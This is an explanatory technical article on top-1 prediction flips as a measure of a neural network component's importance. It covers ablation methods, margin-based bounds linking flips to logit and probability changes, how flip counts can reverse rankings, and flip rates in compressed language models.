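# Top-1 prediction flips as a measure of component importance in neural networks

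## What a top-1 flip is and why it is read as a sign of importance

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into a score for each possible answer. The answer with the highest score is the top-1 prediction. To learn what one part of a network does, researchers often disable it, run the network again on the same input, and check whether the top-1 prediction changes. Such a change is called a flip. The more flips a part's removal causes across inputs, the more important the part seems, and if it causes none, the part seems dispensable. People use this reasoning in interpretability, the study of how trained networks work internally, and also when they compress models or assess the damage that hardware faults can do.

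Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used flips this way on text classifiers with an attention layer, which gives each word or sentence a weight and takes the weighted sum of their representations. Many people had taken a heavy weight as a sign that the word or sentence mattered. To check, Serrano and Smith set one weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one, and reran the classification. They recorded whether the top class changed, which they called a decision flip, and the distance between the old and new output probabilities. Many later studies report both measurements, which do not always agree.

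### From scores to a prediction

The raw scores are called logits. They can be any real numbers, positive or negative. A standard formula, the softmax, turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of class $i$. Take an invented image classifier with three classes, and suppose that for some photograph it produces the logits 2.0 for cat, 1.5 for dog and 0.0 for fox. The exponentials are 7.39, 4.48 and 1.00, which sum to 12.87, and dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of 0.574, 0.348 and 0.078. The top-1 prediction is cat. Since the softmax keeps the order of the scores, the logits alone are enough to read it off.

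This is a clean run, meaning the network is intact and the photograph is unaltered. Two numbers describe how secure the prediction is. The clean confidence is the winner's probability, here 0.574. The clean margin is the winner's logit minus the runner-up's, here 2.0 − 1.5 = 0.5. With a margin of 0.5, cat is $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$ times as probable as dog.

Confidence and margin usually rise together, but the same confidence can go with very different margins. At a confidence of 0.5, the margin is zero if a single rival holds the other half of the probability, but about 6.2 if 500 rivals share that half equally.

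A language model works the same way, except that its classes are tokens (words or pieces of words) and it makes a new prediction at every position in the text. The flip rate is the share of inputs or token positions where a flip occurs. If disabling a component changes the top token at 12 of 200 positions, the flip rate is 6%.

### Components and how to remove one

A component is any part of a network that a researcher can disturb separately. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, give as examples a single neuron, a direction in the space of internal activations, a token embedding, an attention head and an entire layer. These differ greatly in size, so a flip rate is hard to interpret without knowing which component was removed.

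Researchers usually remove a component by overwriting its output, which is called ablation. They run the network once and record the logits, then run it again on the same input, replacing the component's output with another value as soon as the network computes it. The network computes everything downstream as usual from the altered value, and the researchers compare the new logits with the first set.

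Researchers commonly replace the component's output in one of three ways. Zero ablation replaces it with zeros. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a dataset. Resample ablation uses its output on another, randomly drawn input. If a neuron outputs 4 on the current photograph and 3 on average, zero ablation changes its output by 4 and mean ablation by only 1, so the two methods can lead to quite different conclusions about the same neuron. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the mean slightly more principled, because zero has no special meaning for most activations. As Li and Janson point out, the substitute in all three methods carries no information about the current input.

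### One flip and one near miss

For the same photograph, ablating component A of the invented classifier alone slightly lowers the cat score and slightly raises the dog score. Ablating component B alone mostly raises the fox score.

| Run | Logits (cat, dog, fox) | Probabilities | Top-1 | Margin loss | Total variation | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2.0, 1.5, 0.0 | 0.574, 0.348, 0.078 | cat | – | – | – |
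| A ablated | 1.7, 1.8, 0.0 | 0.437, 0.483, 0.080 | dog | 0.6 | 0.137 | 0.040 |
| B ablated | 1.8, 1.4, 1.6 | 0.402, 0.269, 0.329 | cat | 0.3 | 0.251 | 0.182 |

The last three columns are graded measures of each ablation's effect. Margin loss is how far the disturbance lowers the clean winner's lead over its strongest competitor. Without A, cat goes from 0.5 ahead to 0.1 behind, a loss of 0.6. Without B, cat still leads its strongest competitor, which is now fox, by 0.2, a loss of 0.3.

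Total variation and KL divergence compare the whole probability distributions. With $p$ for the clean probabilities and $q$ for those after ablation, they are

$$\mathrm{TV} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|, \qquad \mathrm{KL} = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

Total variation is the amount of probability that has moved between classes, which is 0.137 for A and 0.251 for B. KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio of old to new probabilities, weighted by the old ones. It is zero when nothing has changed, and it is measured in nats because the logarithms are natural.

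Ranking the two components by flips on this photograph puts A first, because only A's removal caused one. But removing B moved nearly twice as much probability, produced a KL divergence more than four times as large, and left the network less confident in "cat" than removing A did. These measures rank B first. Both rankings describe the ablations correctly, so which one a researcher should prefer depends on what "important" means.

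### Three things that "important" can mean

In one sense, a component is important if it changes a particular decision. The network predicts cat with the component and something else without it, so the prediction counterfactually depends on the component. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) traces this idea to David Hume and its formal statement to the later philosopher David Lewis. In Lewis's account, event B depends causally on event A if B would have happened with A and would not have happened without A. Checking for a flip is close to a literal test of this condition, given a particular substitute value for the component.

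Importance can also mean how much the component contributes to the output, whether or not the decision changes. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), which breaks a network's weights into smaller pieces, treats a piece as unimportant on an input to the extent that one can ablate it without affecting the output. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of language models, calls degraded performance after ablation a reasonable definition of importance and measures it by the change in the top token's logit. In this sense, component B matters a good deal.

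Flips can miss contributions of this kind. Serrano and Smith removed either the most heavily weighted sentence or a random one from test documents in four datasets of reviews and user questions. Between 84% and 90% of the documents kept their predicted class in both cases. They suggest that the evidence is often spread over a document. For example, a question about sports may contain several sentences that are each enough to classify it, so deleting one doesn't change the prediction. Mueller describes the general problem as overdetermination, in which several causes are each sufficient for the same effect, so a test that removes them one at a time misses them all.

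Even without such redundancy, a component's contribution may be too small relative to the margin to flip a prediction. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, suppressed eight learned features of an aircraft classifier, one at a time, on images that activated them strongly. Suppressing a feature everywhere in the image lowered the margin by 0.113 on average and changed no predictions. The features therefore had a small effect that a count of flips would miss.

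The remaining meaning is that the network needs the component for a task. This is a claim about performance over many inputs, and *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) puts it as the question whether a component is "necessary for the observed behavior". Li and Janson write it as a gap,

$$\Delta = \mathcal{P}(\text{ablated network}) - \mathcal{P}(\text{full network}),$$

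where $\mathcal{P}$ is the average loss, a measure of error, on inputs chosen to represent the task. The choice of inputs does a lot of work here. Imagine an attention head whose removal flips 1% of tokens in ordinary text, but nearly every token that completes a sum. Its overall flip rate is low, and the network still cannot do arithmetic without it. Need is also relative to the rest of the network, because another component may take over once the first has gone.

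We can use a flip to answer the question about a single decision directly. Using it to answer the other two requires further assumptions about how the component's effects spread across outputs and inputs. Much confusion comes from measuring the effect on a single decision and reporting the result as an answer to one of the other questions.

### Why a flip is not the same as an error

A flip means that the ablated network's top prediction differs from the clean run's. Accuracy depends on agreement with the true label, so a flip can correct an error as well as introduce one. If the photograph above was in fact of a dog, removing component A corrected the classifier.

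Flips in opposite directions can cancel out, leaving accuracy unchanged. Suppose a network answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly. An ablation then makes 40 correct answers wrong and 40 wrong answers correct, and changes 20 wrong answers to different wrong ones. Accuracy stays at 70%, but the flip rate is 10%.

This happens in practice when people compress language models. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compared models with copies that stored their numbers at lower precision, using six compression schemes and seven benchmarks. Accuracy changed by no more than 2%, but with all except the most precise scheme a substantial share of answers changed, up to 13.6%. They didn't count changes from one wrong answer to another, which would raise their figures on multiple-choice tests by roughly another 20 to 40%. Changes from right to wrong and from wrong to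 right nearly cancelled out, even though there are more ways to be wrong than right. Dutta and colleagues explain that wrong answers tend to have smaller margins, so a larger share of them change, and some of those change to the correct option.

These experiments disturb a whole model at once, but flips are counted the same way when a single component is ablated. To learn what a component does in the existing network, it is better to compare the ablated network's prediction with the clean prediction than with the label, because an ablation that corrects an error is as good evidence that the component affected the output as one that causes an error. To find out whether the network would perform worse without the component, one also needs the labels.

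### The case for counting flips, and the worry

Counting flips only requires comparing the answers from two runs, without choosing a scale or reference class. It needs no labels, so it works on any available text or images. The result is also easier to understand than a figure like 0.04 nats, because "the answer changed on 6% of inputs" makes sense to someone who has never heard of a logit.

The best argument is that many applications use only the top-1 prediction. Dutta and colleagues observe that users typically care about a model's answers, not the probabilities behind them. Almeida Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, gives examples that require exact agreement, such as reusing stored outputs or testing a new version of a model against the old one. Another example is speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model drafts tokens for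 a larger one to check. When the larger model always picks its top token, it accepts a drafted token exactly when the two top-1 predictions agree. A flip there leads directly to a rejected token, so it matters whether or not it indicates anything else about the model.

Researchers who use ablation to find out how a network works are more wary of flips. Heimersheim and Nanda grant that accuracy is in some sense the metric people care about, and they think yes-or-no measures can suit the final check of a hypothesis, but they advise against them for exploration. Usually many components contribute to an answer and none is decisive, so a yes-or-no measure may miss large contributors that fail to cross the threshold, or attribute the whole effect to the one that happens to push the network over it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) also reports the share of flipped predictions,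 but relies mainly on the change in the difference between two logits. The flip is a "hard" 0-1 counterpart of that measure.

A flip, however, depends on both how removing the component changes the scores and how large the clean margin was. Suppose the invented classifier is given a second photograph and produces the logits 3.5, 1.5 and 0.0. Ablating component A again lowers the cat logit by 0.3 and raises the dog logit by 0.3. The margin shrinks by 0.6, as it did for the first photograph, but this time it started at 2.0, so cat still wins by 1.4 and the prediction does not flip.

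Averaging over many inputs does not remove the problem. If intervening on a component lowers the margin by 0.6 on every input, its flip rate is the share of inputs with a clean margin below 0.6. That share might be 30% on a set of hard photographs and 3% on a set of easy ones, so the component would appear ten times as important on the hard set even though its effect is identical. The margins can also be read from the clean output, before any intervention. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) makes this point about perturbed images and argues that a test that counts flips can therefore add information only through the size and direction of the change in the logits.

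Comparing two components on the same inputs is safer, since both then face the same margins. But as in the example of component B, the ablation that moves less probability can still have the higher flip rate. A flip rate depends on both the component and how many inputs in the test set have small margins, and the contribution of each has to be worked out case by case.

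## What a flip proves about the margin and the size of the disturbance

A researcher can use the top prediction's lead in the clean run to work out exactly what a flip proves about the disturbance, and what remains unknown if the prediction doesn't flip.

### A flip sets a minimum size for the displacement

Write $z$ for the clean logits and $z'$ for the logits after the disturbance. Their difference, $\Delta = z' - z$, is the logit displacement, a list with one number for each class. Its norm is its overall length, $\|\Delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \Delta_i^2}$. Let $w$ be the class that wins the clean run and $\gamma$ the clean margin. Kalita and Singh prove that a flip requires

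$$\gamma \le \sqrt{2}\,\|\Delta\|_2 .$$

The result is stated for altered images, but its proof uses only the two lists of logits, so it also holds for an ablation.

Suppose that class $j$ catches up with or overtakes $w$, so that $z'_j \ge z'_w$. (Kalita and Singh count a tie as a flip.) In the clean run the runner-up was $\gamma$ behind the winner and every other class was at least that far behind, so $z_w - z_j \ge \gamma$. The new gap between $w$ and $j$ is the old gap plus the change in it:

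$$0 \ge z'_w - z'_j = (z_w - z_j) + (\Delta_w - \Delta_j) \ge \gamma + \Delta_w - \Delta_j .$$

Rearranging gives $\gamma \le \Delta_j - \Delta_w$. In words, class $j$ must have gained on the winner by at least the clean margin.

That gain is at most $a + b$, where $a = |\Delta_w|$ and $b = |\Delta_j|$. Because $(a-b)^2$ is never negative, $a + b \le \sqrt{2}\sqrt{a^2 + b^2}$. Since $w$ and $j$ are different classes, $a^2$ and $b^2$ are separate terms in the sum of squares inside $\|\Delta\|_2$, so $\sqrt{a^2 + b^2} \le \|\Delta\|_2$. The gain is therefore at most $\sqrt{2}\|\Delta\|_2$, which gives the inequality.

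In the invented classifier from the previous section, ablating component A changed the cat, dog and fox logits by −0.3, +0.3 and 0. The norm of that displacement is 0.424, and multiplying by $\sqrt{2}$ gives 0.6. The first photograph had a margin of 0.5, which is below 0.6, so a flip was possible, and it happened. The inequality rules out a flip for the second photograph, which had a margin of 2.0.

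Component A also shows why the constant cannot be smaller than $\sqrt{2}$. It moved only the winner and its closest rival, by equal amounts in opposite directions, which closes the gap as much as a displacement of that length can. Two logits cannot both move by the full length of the displacement, so a cruder proof that allows this gives a looser constant of 2. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) covers other ways of measuring length. For instance, if length is the largest change in any single logit, a flip requires some logit to change by at least half the margin.

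How much a flip proves therefore depends on the margin before the disturbance. A flip from a margin of 5 proves that the displacement had a norm of at least 3.54, while a margin of 0.1 gives a lower bound of only 0.07, which almost any disturbance would exceed. One flip on a confident input is therefore stronger evidence that a component has large effects than many flips on inputs where the top two predictions were nearly tied.

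### Guarantees built on the same inequality

Robustness researchers use this inequality to guarantee that small changes to an input cannot alter a prediction. If moving the input by a distance $\varepsilon$ moves the logits by at most $L\varepsilon$, where $L$ is a Lipschitz constant, then no input change shorter than $\gamma/(\sqrt{2}L)$ can cause a flip. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) derives this condition, which Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama built into a training method in 2018.

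A large margin alone does not guarantee that a small disturbance will leave the top prediction unchanged. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) points out that an ordinary network may have a much larger margin than a network with a small Lipschitz constant and still lose it after a much smaller change to the input. Likewise, a margin of 2 may be less secure against ablation in one network than in another.

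In an ablation study, the experimenter doesn't need to know $L$ because they can measure the displacement directly. The inequality must then hold, so Kalita and Singh warn against treating it as a finding. Checking that no input with $\gamma > \sqrt{2}\|\Delta\|_2$ flipped tests only whether the code recorded the logits properly.

The inequality can also certify new inputs against flips without running their disturbed versions. With 99 calibration inputs, the threshold is the 95th smallest value of $\sqrt{2}\|\Delta\|_2$ after disturbing each one, which requires no labels. A new input gets a certificate if its clean margin exceeds this threshold. If the new input and the calibration inputs are interchangeable draws from the same source, the probability that an input gets a certificate and then flips is at most 5%.

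Counting flips on inputs with margins that large cannot rank components whose displacements are in the usual range, because those components will cause almost no flips.

### The same kind of limit in probabilities

Almeida Felicio proves a similar result about probabilities. Let $\delta$ be the clean probability margin, meaning the winner's probability minus the runner-up's. Her Lemma 1 says that a flip requires

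$$\mathrm{TV} \ge \frac{\delta}{2}.$$

Let $p$ and $q$ be the clean and disturbed probabilities, and suppose that class $j$ wins the disturbed run, so $q_j \ge q_w$. Class $j$ was at least $\delta$ behind in the clean run. Adding the non-negative amount $q_j - q_w$ gives

$$\delta \le p_w - p_j \le (p_w - q_w) + (q_j - p_j).$$

The first bracket is how much probability the old winner lost, and the second is how much the new winner gained. Total variation equals the total probability lost across the classes that fell, which is also the total gained across the classes that rose. Neither bracket can exceed it, so $\delta \le 2\,\mathrm{TV}$.

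In the first photograph, cat had a probability of 0.574 and dog 0.348, so $\delta$ was 0.226 and a flip required a total variation of at least 0.113. Ablating component A produced a total variation of 0.137, slightly more than the minimum.

The lemma also limits the flip rate over a whole text. Choose any threshold $h$, and let $F(h)$ be the share of positions with a probability margin below $h$. All of those might flip. The remaining positions can flip only if their own total variation is at least $h/2$, and the average limits how many positions can reach that level. So

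$$\text{flip rate} \le F(h) + \frac{2\,\overline{\mathrm{TV}}}{h},$$

where $\overline{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the mean total variation. Suppose that 10% of positions have a probability margin below 0.2 and that the mean total variation is 0.01. At most 10% of positions can then have a total variation of 0.1 or more, so the flip rate is at most 20%.

This upper limit on the flip rate is loose. If $F(h)$ grows in proportion to $h$ near zero, the best choice of threshold gives a limit that grows with the square root of the mean total variation. But the flip rates that Almeida Felicio measured in compressed language models grew roughly in proportion to total variation itself.

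### Why neither result has a converse

Both results show that a flip requires a large enough disturbance. A large disturbance doesn't necessarily cause a flip, because it may not reduce the top prediction's margin over any alternative.

In the invented classifier, for example, ablating component B changed the three logits by −0.2, −0.1 and +1.6. The norm of this change is 1.62, and $\sqrt{2}$ times that is 2.28, more than four times the clean margin of 0.5. Total variation was 0.251, more than twice the minimum required for a flip. The prediction was still cat because most of the change was in the logit for fox, which had started 2.0 below cat's.

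A displacement can be large without changing the output probabilities. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding the same amount to every logit has no effect on them. In a language model with a 50,000-token vocabulary, adding 1 to every logit produces a displacement with a norm of about 224. Subtracting the average change from every entry before computing the norm removes this uniform shift, and the inequality still holds because the gaps between logits stay the same.

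A large disturbance can also strengthen the winning class. If an ablation raises that class's probability from 0.40 to 0.90, the total variation distance between the two output distributions is at least 0.50, but the top prediction doesn't flip. With $K$ classes, a flip is guaranteed only when total variation exceeds $1 - 1/K$, because a class that wins both runs must have a probability of at least $1/K$ in each. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that threshold is 0.99998.

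The absence of a flip proves only that the margin loss was smaller than the clean margin, and on a confident input that loss can still be very large. The absence of flips therefore puts no useful upper limit on the size of a disturbance, so it doesn't establish that a component is dispensable.

### An approximate count of flips

The exact results give limits. Estimating how many flips a small disturbance will cause also requires knowing how many inputs lie close to a tie.

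Suppose a disturbance lowers every margin by 0.1, and so flips the inputs with clean margins below 0.1. If margins near zero have a density of 0.2 per nat, meaning that a narrow band of margins contains 0.2 times its width as a share of all inputs, then about $0.2 \times 0.1$, or 2%, will flip. (A gap between two logits equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so nats are the right unit.)

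Real disturbances change different margins by different amounts. Let $g$ be the gap between the top two tokens in the clean run and $\Delta g$ the change in that gap. Only a decrease can flip the prediction, so averaging the same calculation over all inputs gives

$$\text{flip rate} \approx \rho(0)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(-\Delta g,\,0)\big],$$

where $\rho(0)$ is the density of margins at zero and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average. If increases and decreases are equally common and equally large, the decreases account for half of the mean absolute change. That gives Almeida Felicio's first-order count:

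$$\text{flip rate} \approx \frac{\rho(0)\,\mathbb{E}|\Delta g|}{2}.$$

With a density of 0.2 and a mean absolute change of 0.1, the estimate is 1%, half of what the one-sided disturbance produced.

The formula assumes that changes are symmetric in sign, that their size and direction do not depend on the clean margin, and that they are small compared with the range over which the density of margins varies. It also ignores flips in which a third token overtakes the leader. Almeida Felicio proves that this omission is harmless in one idealised case, where the disturbance adds independent normal noise to every logit. Halving the noise halves the number of flips between the top two tokens but roughly quarters the number of flips to any other token, because both the runner-up and that token must then be close to the leader.

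These assumptions suit compression fairly well. In her measurements on compressed models, the gap between the top two predictions shrank about as often as it grew at positions close to a tie, but an ablation is a different kind of disturbance.

### Why removing a helpful component breaks the assumptions

Heimersheim and Nanda describe a hypothetical component that always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1. In the prompt "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", the correct next word is "Mary", and the component increases the logit lead of "Mary" over "John" by 1. Removing the component always reduces that lead by 1.

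If a component adds 1 nat to every prompt's top-1 margin, and the density of margins $\rho$ is roughly flat up to 1 nat, removing the component flips a fraction of about $\rho(0)$ of the prompts. Removing a component that instead subtracts 1 nat from every margin flips nothing, because every margin widens. The mean absolute change is 1 nat in both cases, so the first-order count predicts a flip rate of $\rho(0)/2$ for each, which is too low for the first component and too high for the second.

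Independence fails for a related reason. The clean margin already includes the component's contribution. Suppose the rest of a network gives the right answer a lead of 0.5 on every input, and one component adds an amount uniformly distributed between 0 and 6. Clean margins then run from 0.5 to 6.5. Removing the component lowers the margin by 3 on average but never causes a flip, because the largest losses fall on the inputs with the largest margins, and the lead of 0.5 always remains. If the same losses were randomly reassigned among the inputs, about 42% of the inputs would flip.

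Some of this dependence appears even when a component has no tendency to help the right answer. If the gap between two classes is the sum of many independent, normally distributed contributions with mean zero, the class that comes out ahead will usually have received help from any given component, because that help is part of why it came out ahead. Removing a component that accounts for a tenth of the gap's variance reduces the winner's margin by a tenth on average, which is 0.5 at a margin of 5 but only 0.02 at a margin of 0.2. Close to a tie, losses and gains still nearly balance, so the approximate count of flips may remain reasonable. But the count misses most of the large losses, because they occur at wider margins, where they rarely cause flips.

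Compression and random noise disturb a sum that is already complete, while ablation removes one of the terms that determined the top prediction. There is therefore less reason to expect the effects of ablation to be symmetric or unrelated to the margin.

### A case where flips reverse the ranking

In a constructed example, a network chooses between two classes on ten inputs, five with a clean margin of 5 and five with a clean margin of 0.2. Ablating component C lowers only the large margins, by 4 each. Ablating component D lowers only the small margins, by 0.3 each.

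| | C ablated | D ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Margin on each affected input | 5 → 1 | 0.2 → −0.1 |
| Flips among ten inputs | 0 | 5 |
| Mean margin loss over ten inputs | 2.0 | 0.15 |
| Winner's probability on each affected input | 0.993 → 0.731 | 0.550 → 0.475 |
| Total variation per affected input | 0.262 | 0.075 |
| KL divergence per affected input (nats) | 0.28 | 0.011 |

C has a larger effect than D on every graded measure, with more than thirteen times the mean margin loss and about 25 times the KL divergence. But C only reduces near certainty to moderate confidence, which leaves the top prediction unchanged, while D flips it by lowering its probability from just above one half to just below. Measuring importance by flips therefore makes D look critical and C look irrelevant.

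The flip count correctly describes what a user of the answers would see, but it is very sensitive to the clean margins and can change even when the components' contributions do not. If the five confident inputs had margins of 3 instead of 5 and removing C still lowered them by 4, C's flip rate would rise from 0 to 50%. If the five close inputs had margins of 0.4 instead of 0.2, D's flip rate would fall from 50% to 0.

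### When flips rank components correctly

The reversal can occur only if component effects vary with the margin. If a component's margin losses have the same distribution at every clean margin, flips are a much more reliable measure of its importance.

Suppose that a component's margin loss varies from input to input like a normal variable with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, whatever the margin. The probability of a flip at margin $\gamma$ is then the probability that the loss is at least $\gamma$:

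$$P(\text{flip} \mid \gamma) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu - \gamma}{s}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. With a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, the flip probability is about 62% at a margin of 0.2 and about 0.6% at a margin of 3. The component has the same effects in both places, but its flip rate differs by a factor of about 100.

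A second component with the same standard deviation and a larger mean has a higher flip probability at every margin. Its expected flip rate is therefore higher on any set of inputs, as long as both components are tested on the same set. With enough inputs, flip rates will reliably rank the two components correctly.

Two components keep the same order at every margin only if their flip-probability curves do not cross. A component with a mean loss of zero and a standard deviation of 3 has a flip probability of 47% at a margin of 0.2 and 16% at a margin of 3. The component above has probabilities of 62% and 0.6% at the same margins, so it ranks higher on close inputs and lower on confident ones. Their order therefore depends on the test set, although neither component's effects depend on the margin.

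#### Comparing components tested on different inputs

The same curves make it possible to compare flip rates from different sets of inputs. Epidemiologists have a similar problem when they compare death rates in a young country and an old one. They take the death rate at each age in each country and apply both sets of rates to one standard population. With flips, the clean margin plays the part of age. The overall flip rate is the average of the curve over the margins in the test set,

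$$\text{flip rate} = \int_0^\infty P(\text{flip} \mid \gamma)\,\rho(\gamma)\,d\gamma,$$

and the remedy is to use one common density $\rho$ for every component.

In a constructed case, component E has a mean loss of 0.5 and component F has a mean loss of 1.0, both with a standard deviation of 1. Each input has a margin of either 0.2 or 3. The margin is 0.2 for 70% of inputs in the hard set and 10% of inputs in the easy set.

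| Component | Flips at margin 0.2 | Flips at margin 3 | Hard set | Easy set | Common set, half of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E, mean loss 0.5 | 62% | 0.6% | 43% | 6.7% | 31% |
| F, mean loss 1.0 | 79% | 2.3% | 56% | 9.9% | 41% |

If one researcher tests E on the hard set and another tests F on the easy set, they will report flip rates of 43% and 9.9%, and E will look more than four times as important as F. Applying each component's flip probabilities to the common set gives 31% for E and 41% for F, which correctly ranks F first.

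With real data, one would sort the inputs into bands by clean margin, measure the flip rate in each band, and average the rates with fixed weights. This works only if both test sets contain enough inputs in every band. It also assumes that a component acts the same way on both sets once the margin is held fixed, which is doubtful if one set is arithmetic and the other is fiction. Component C from the previous example would still have a flip rate of zero under any weighting of the two margins, because it causes no flip at 5 or at 0.2, while D causes a flip only at 0.2.

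Test sets can differ even when everyone uses the same text. Many researchers study features extracted by a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to express a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They usually ablate each feature at the token where it is most active, so each feature has its own test positions. In *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, Noël (2026) trained six dictionaries on one language model from the same starting point, so that features could be matched across all six. A feature was most active at the same token in any two dictionaries only 13.9% of the time.

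Noël measured the effects with KL divergence. Disagreement between dictionaries about particular features accounted for 7.6% of the variance when each dictionary chose its own positions, but a share indistinguishable from zero when all six used the same positions. The experiment did not isolate the margin from other differences between tokens, but a flip rate measured at self-chosen positions would have the same problem, and using shared positions is a simpler solution than reweighting.

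### Probability-based measures depend on confidence too

Measuring the change in probability instead of counting flips removes the threshold and its sharp jump, but the result still depends partly on the clean run.

With two classes and a margin of $\gamma$, the winner's probability is $p = 1/(1 + e^{-\gamma})$. Suppose an ablation lowers the margin by 1. If the margin starts at 5, the original winner's probability falls from 0.993 to 0.982, a drop of about 0.011. If it starts at 0.5, the probability falls from 0.622 to 0.378, a drop of about 0.245. The second drop is more than twenty times as large, even though the effect on the logits is the same. KL divergence is also much larger in the second case, at about 0.122 nats compared with 0.005.

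The curve that turns margins into probabilities has slope $p(1-p)$, so a small change in the margin changes the probability $p$ by about $p(1-p)$ times as much. That factor is 0.25 at a tie and less than 0.007 at a margin of 5. It also appears in the KL divergence, which is roughly $\tfrac{1}{2}p(1-p)$ times the square of the change in the margin.

This can reverse a ranking even without a threshold. If component C had lowered the five large margins by 1 instead of 4, its mean margin loss would have been 0.5, still more than three times D's. But total variation per affected input would have been 0.011 for C and 0.075 for D, and KL divergence would have been 0.005 and 0.011. Both measures would have ranked D first, as the flip count does.

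Almeida Felicio's analysis explains why total variation and flips so often agree. Total variation weights each margin change by $p(1-p)$, and the area under that weight from a margin of zero upwards is one half, because $p$ rises from 0.5 to 1. If only two tokens compete and the density of margins is flat wherever the weight is not negligible, mean total variation is $\rho(0)\,\mathbb{E}|\Delta g|/2$, which is also the first-order count of flips. Total variation resembles a flip count with a smoothed threshold, so agreement between the two is weak evidence that baseline confidence has not influenced the result.

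The choice of measure affects published maps of where a model stores information. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports experiments to locate factual recall in the language model GPT-2 XL by copying activations between runs. The effects seemed more concentrated at the last token of the subject's name when measured by probability than by the difference between two logits. With one way of altering the prompt, the concentration ratio was 4.33 for probability and 1.22 for the logit difference. The paper also argues that probability can overlook components that work against the answer. For example, if the winner's probability is already 0.993, ablating a component that held it back can raise it by at most 0.007, however strongly the component opposed it.

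Heimersheim and Nanda similarly warn that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point. Where measures disagree, they trust the logit difference most. A transformer language model adds up its components' contributions to produce its output, so a component can easily add a fixed amount to a logit difference but cannot directly add a fixed amount to a probability. Margin loss has the same advantage as long as the strongest competitor stays the same.

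A weakness of margin loss is that its scale depends on the network. Dividing all the logits in both runs by 2 halves every margin loss and changes the total variation, but leaves every flip unchanged. A mean margin loss of 2 in one network and 1 in another may therefore reflect only a difference in logit scale, which would not affect their flip rates. Dividing margin losses by the network's typical clean margin removes the unit, but it makes the score depend on the test set's margins again.

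## Where flips fall when a whole model or its input is disturbed

Researchers can disturb a prediction without singling out any component, for example by storing all of a model's weights at lower precision or adding typing errors to its input. If the resulting flips occur mostly on inputs where the model's top two predictions were nearly tied, we learn little about a component by finding the same pattern after ablating it.

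Most of this work concerns compressed language models. Dutta and colleagues, who compared compression schemes, made flips a common measure of damage that doesn't show up in accuracy. They also found that flips correlated with KL divergence. Almeida Felicio asked how many flips a given divergence implies.

### Flips in 802 altered language models

Almeida Felicio disturbed 19 open language models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, in nine ways. Three methods stored the weights at lower precision, and three set a share of the weights to zero. The other three removed layers, added random noise to the weights, or reduced the precision of the cache that stores a model's results for earlier tokens. This produced 802 altered copies, which she tested on five collections of text.

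A single changed token can alter everything a model writes afterwards, so two freely generated texts soon stop being comparable. She therefore fixed the text in advance, gave the original and the altered model the same preceding tokens at every position, and compared their predictions for the next token.

The median ratio of flip rate to mean total variation was 1.05, and 95% of the altered copies had a ratio between 0.89 and 1.29. A copy with a mean total variation of 0.04, for example, typically had a flip rate of about 4.2%. The inequality between flips and total variation doesn't explain this close match, because the copies reached a median of only 16% of the limit it sets.

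The clean run's probabilities mostly explain this result. Almeida Felicio used the original models' probabilities to simulate adding independent random noise to the logits, choosing the amount of noise to match each compressed copy's KL divergence. The simulation used no information about how compression had changed the weights, yet it predicted the ratio of flips to total variation for each model and text with a median error of 3.2%. If the size of this kind of disturbance is known, the clean probabilities are enough to estimate how many flips it will cause.

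The flip rate is a poor guide to what a compression method damaged. On one model and one text, all nine kinds of disturbance produced nearly the same number of flips at the same KL divergence. Removing layers deviated most from the common curve, with about 5.5% fewer flips than predicted.

Similar flip rates can also accompany very different changes in accuracy. Almeida Felicio compared two ways of deleting weights from Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, at the same KL divergence and nearly the same flip rate. Deleting the smallest weights lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 33.3 percentage points. Wanda, a method that also considers how strong each weight's input usually is, raised it by 4.8 points. Two components with equal flip rates could differ just as much in how they affect the model's accuracy.

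### Why KL divergence converts differently on different texts

KL divergence grows with the square of a small change in the logits, so the flip rate should be proportional to the square root of the KL divergence. This nearly held for any one model and text, but the ratio of the flip rate to that square root ranged from 0.130 to 0.565 across models and texts. At a KL divergence of 0.01 nats, these ratios correspond to flip rates of 1.3% and 5.7%.

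Most of this fourfold variation comes from whether one takes the square root before or after averaging. Suppose that every position in text A has a KL divergence of 0.01 nats, while in text B one position in ten has 0.1 nats and the rest have none. Both texts have a mean of 0.01, whose square root is 0.1. Taking the square root at each position and then averaging gives 0.1 for text A but 0.032 for text B. The number of flips follows this second calculation more closely, so text B will have about a third as many flips as text A.

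Real texts differ in this way because models are more confident on some than on others. In GSM8K solutions, models are nearly certain of most tokens, and a few tokens account for almost all of the divergence. Almeida Felicio found that the mean of the square roots of the per-token divergences was 0.38 times the square root of their mean on GSM8K and 0.75 times on natural text. The same mean KL divergence therefore produced fewer flips on GSM8K.

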